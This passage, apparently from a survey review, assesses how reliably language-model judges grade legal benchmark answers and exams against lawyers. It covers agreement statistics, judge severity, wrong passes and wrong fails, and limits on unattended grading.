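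The drafting result is based on only 20 documents, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from .40 to .88. Shi and colleagues chose Gemini as the best of three judges and reported its results on the same answers they had used to choose it, which probably makes it look a little better than it is. Testing Gemini on a second sample would have corrected for that.

### Agreement on single rubric items

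Two other teams checked the judge's verdicts on individual yes-or-no items. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) drew 50 questions at random from the benchmark of 649 Chinese consultation and exam questions in *LEXRUBRIC* and had three legal experts mark six models' answers. Their judge, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with an expert on 79% of the items on average, with a kappa of .59.

They don't report how well the experts agreed with one another, so it's hard to tell whether .59 is close to the best a judge could do. The kappa between the two experts who marked items for PRBench was also .59, but on different questions.

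Qwen's ranking of the six models had a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of .80 with the experts' rankings. Six models form 15 pairs, so Qwen and an expert disagreed on the order of one or two pairs. Three other judges' rankings correlated with Qwen's at .97 to .99. The two results can't be compared fairly, so they don't add to the evidence that judges agree with each other better than with people. The other judges ranked all 18 models in the benchmark, including four that scored below 20%, which any judge would put at the bottom. The experts ranked only six, two of which were .09 points apart in the full results.

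The check cost about $221, while writing the reference answers and rubrics cost about $154,000. Each expert got about $1.50 for marking six answers to a question, which means about 114 verdicts at the benchmark's average of 19 items. It would have been worth paying the experts for more time.

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does report how well its lawyers agreed. The benchmark has 413 questions on US law, and an answer counts as correct only if it meets every rubric item and its sources check out. Three attorneys and three candidate judges marked 341 items from 45 answers to 15 questions. The table compares each judge with the attorneys' majority. The last two columns convert the published percentages into numbers of items.

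| Judge | Agreement | Kappa | Passed, but attorneys failed it | Failed, but attorneys passed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87.4% | .715 | 19 | 24 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.4% | .726 | 10 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86.5% | .708 | 11 | 35 |

Drozdov and colleagues chose GPT-5.4, although Gemini had a slightly higher kappa, because GPT-5.4's errors were more balanced. It passed 66.3% of the items, close to the attorneys' 67.7%. Balanced errors matter because one wrong "fail" makes the whole answer wrong. GPT-5.4 agreed with the attorneys' majority on 39 of the 45 whole answers (86.7%).

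They also report no leniency toward related models, because each judge agreed least with the attorneys on answers from its own company's models. That doesn't rule out leniency, since a judge that passed mistakes by related models would also disagree with the attorneys more on those answers. Checking for leniency requires knowing whether the extra disagreements were wrong passes or wrong fails, and they don't report that.

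The validation now supports a much larger ranking, Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* leaderboard (2026), where a model judge grades all the answers and 91 models had results by November 5, 2026. Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 55.77% (116 of 208 test questions), up from the paper's best score of 42.9%. Three models tied for second with 55.29% (115 questions). The judge's grades differ from attorneys' grades on about one answer in eight, so a one-question lead is too small to establish which model is better.

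### Why a judge can seem to beat the lawyers

In the same validation, two attorneys agreed with each other on 83.4% of the items, with a kappa of .64. All three judges agreed more closely with the majority, but this doesn't show that they grade better than attorneys. Nagl points out that the two figures aren't directly comparable, because the judges' verdicts were compared with a majority of three, which is more reliable than one attorney.

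A simple model shows how much this can matter. Suppose each item has a correct verdict, each attorney gives it with probability p, and their errors are independent. Two attorneys agree when both are right or both are wrong:

Agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

This equals 83.4% when p is about .91. The majority of three such attorneys is right about 97.7% of the time. A fourth, equally accurate attorney would agree with the majority on .91 × .977 + .09 × .023, or about 89% of the items. GPT-5.4's 87.4% is slightly below that. Attorneys' errors aren't really independent, because some items are ambiguous for everyone, but the calculation illustrates how an ordinary attorney could also agree with the majority more often than attorneys agree with each other.

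(The text of the paper describes the 83.4% as the attorneys' agreement with their majority, while the table describes it as agreement between pairs of attorneys. The calculation follows the table, as Nagl does.)

The fix is to measure the judge and the lawyers against the same reference. A developer can calculate the judge's agreement with each lawyer separately, then compare the average with the lawyers' agreement with each other. The alternative annotator test similarly leaves out one lawyer and compares both the judge and that lawyer with the remaining lawyers. On whole answers, GPT-5.4 did not exceed the attorneys' baseline of 87.9%, even though it had the advantage of being compared with the majority.

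### High marks for failed judgments

The worst published result comes from Poland. The National Appeal Chamber hears disputes over public contracts, and candidates to join it have 120 minutes to write a case analysis worth up to 100 points. Karp and colleagues tested three models from 2025 or earlier on this task: GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and the Polish model Bielik. The official committee and a language model both graded the resulting draft judgments.

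According to Nagl, the judge gave the three judgments 85 to 90 points, even though it had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The committee gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three for fundamental errors. The two scores for each judgment therefore differ by at least 48 points, far more than ordinary disagreement between examiners would explain.

A judge can therefore be given the correct solution and still miss an error that a lawyer considers fatal. A rubric item that fails an answer for such an error might have helped, but Nagl notes that nobody tested this.

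Three judgments in one exam can't show how often this happens, and a newer judge might well have caught the errors. But the result shows why high average agreement isn't enough for decisions about individuals. Karp and colleagues argue that law needs grading that is always correct, not just "correct on average". Human examiners don't meet that standard either, but they rarely make errors as large as giving 85 points to a paper that deserves 37.

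### The minority reading of a Thai rule

The problem in the Thai bar-exam study was that the three examiners disagreed on a legal point that the grading regulation left open. Most of the 26 judges followed the majority of the examiners, and none followed the minority reading, which was also defensible.

Nagl reports that the examiners disagreed a lot overall, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .36. Alpha rose to .75 where the regulation was explicit, which suggests that much of the disagreement came from gaps in the rules. Scores from three of the judges correlated with the examiners' scores at .52 to .76.

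If a developer had treated the majority's grade as correct, the judges' agreement with one another would have counted as accuracy. The validation would have shown good agreement, but not that a student whose script went to the third examiner would have got a very different grade. Using more judges wouldn't have helped, because nearly all of them leaned the same way.

This sample is tiny too, with 15 answers and one examiner holding the minority view. Using 26 judges doesn't make it much larger, since models tend to share their errors. The reference answer may also have led the judges to the majority's reading. The result shows that judges can all side with one reading of an open rule, but not that they usually do.

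For questions like this, Nagl recommends accepting a set of defensible grades instead of forcing the lawyers to agree on one. In a study outside law that Nagl cites, judges chosen because they agreed with forced single labels performed up to 31% worse. During blind grading, the lawyers could note which other grades they would accept, and the developer could then count the judge as wrong only if its grade falls outside that set.

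### Strict and lenient judges

Severity is a judge's general tendency to give lower or higher grades than the lawyers do for the same answers. The simplest measure is the average difference:

Severity = average lawyer's grade − average judge's grade

A positive value means that the judge is strict, and a negative value means that it is lenient. Correlation can't reveal severity.

Nagl cites an audit of essay grading in which model updates shifted severity by up to 133 points out of 1,000. A proportional shift on the German 18-point scale would be about 2.4 points.

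A developer can correct for severity by adding the average difference back to every score. This doesn't affect a ranking of models as long as one judge grades all of them, but it does change who passes an exam. Nagl distinguishes between helping a judge apply the examiner's criteria, through better prompts or examples, and refitting the weights or the grade table to match past human scores. Refitting changes the standard, so the examiner has to approve it.

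A judge's severity also affects the results when someone uses its scores to improve a legal AI system. In a 2026 experiment that Nagl co-authored and summarizes, the team tuned the prompts for models answering LEXam questions. Prompts tuned with a strict judge overfitted to it, meaning that the tuning partly matched that judge's particular preferences instead of improving the legal answers. Prompts tuned with a lenient judge transferred better to other judges.

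A possible explanation is that a strict judge deducts points for small departures from a particular kind of answer, so tuning pushes the system to produce that kind. Whatever the explanation, a developer who tunes a system with one judge should measure the improvement with another, and have lawyers grade some answers from before and after tuning. If only the first judge's scores rise, the answers probably haven't improved.

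### Counting wrong passes and wrong fails

For an exam with a pass mark, the most useful result is a separate count of wrong passes, where the grader passes a script that the lawyers fail, and wrong fails, where the grader fails a script that the lawyers pass. An overall agreement figure doesn't distinguish between the two.

In the US validation, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each disagreed with the attorneys on 43 items, but their mix of errors differed. Of the about 110 items the attorneys failed, GPT-5.4 passed 19 (17%) and Gemini passed 10 (9%). The other disagreements, 24 for GPT-5.4 and 33 for Gemini, were items that the attorneys passed and the model failed. GPT-5.4's more even split is an advantage for a benchmark because wrong passes and wrong fails partly cancel out in the average, but they don't cancel out for individual students. In an exam that admits people to legal practice, a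 wrong pass may harm future clients and a wrong fail may keep a student out of the profession, so the examiner has to decide how many of each to tolerate.

The sample must contain enough failing scripts to measure how often the grader passes a script that should fail. Nagl mentions a Brazilian bar-exam benchmark whose developers checked their judge on three candidates' scripts, all of which had passed, so the test could not have found a wrong pass. The Polish comparison had only three scripts, all failing, and the grader got all three wrong.

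Even if the judge correctly fails all 30 scripts that the lawyers failed, it could still wrongly pass nearly 10% of failing scripts in general, at 95% confidence. To bring that upper limit below 5%, the judge would have to grade about 60 failing scripts without a wrong pass. If a fifth of students fail, a random sample would need about 300 scripts to contain that many, so it makes sense to add failing and borderline scripts on purpose. The developer then has to report the results for these scripts separately, because they would distort the overall agreement rate.

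The size of each error also matters. If the judge passes a script with 4 points and three lawyers give it 3, 3 and 4, the call is close, and another three lawyers might have passed it. If all three lawyers give it 1, the judge has missed something serious.

### Uses that the validations support

Nagl thinks the strongest case for using model judges is to give feedback on practice exams. Law students get little feedback before their graded exams, and in an American study, individual feedback raised their grades. A wrong score also does less harm on a practice exam than on a real one. But nobody has shown that feedback from a model improves learning in law, and generous grades could mislead students about how ready they are. Nagl therefore recommends telling students how uncertain the feedback is.

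For benchmarks, Nagl prefers a judge that uses an expert's rubric and that the developers have validated against legal experts, as in PLawBench and Legal Research Bench. The validations support this design fairly well when the models' scores are far apart, but much less when they differ by a point or less.

A judge could also be a second reader for exams, flagging scripts where its score differs from the examiner's. When Cope and colleagues reviewed the largest score differences on their American exams, they found mistakes by both the professor and GPT-5. Nagl finds this use plausible but barely tested. The examiner should grade the script before seeing the judge's score. It is unclear how often examiners would notice the error when a judge is wrong but sounds certain.

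Sending only the difficult cases to a person may not save much work. In a calculus exam that Nagl cites, people had to grade about 70% of the items for the combined result to be as accurate as human grading.

Nagl found no study that validates grading for credit without an examiner. German law is also an obstacle, because it requires the examiner to read and evaluate each script personally. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person. From December 2, 2027, the EU's AI Act will impose duties, including human oversight, on universities that use systems for evaluating students and on the providers that supply them.

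Nagl declares a stake in these conclusions. Nagl works on rubric judges, is building one for German exams, and cites five of their own works in the survey, including BenGER. The ratings of the grading methods are also one person's reading of the evidence. This is a reason for caution about Nagl's preference for rubrics over pairwise comparison, because it favours the kind of system Nagl builds. It is less of a concern for the conclusion against unattended grading, which goes against that interest.
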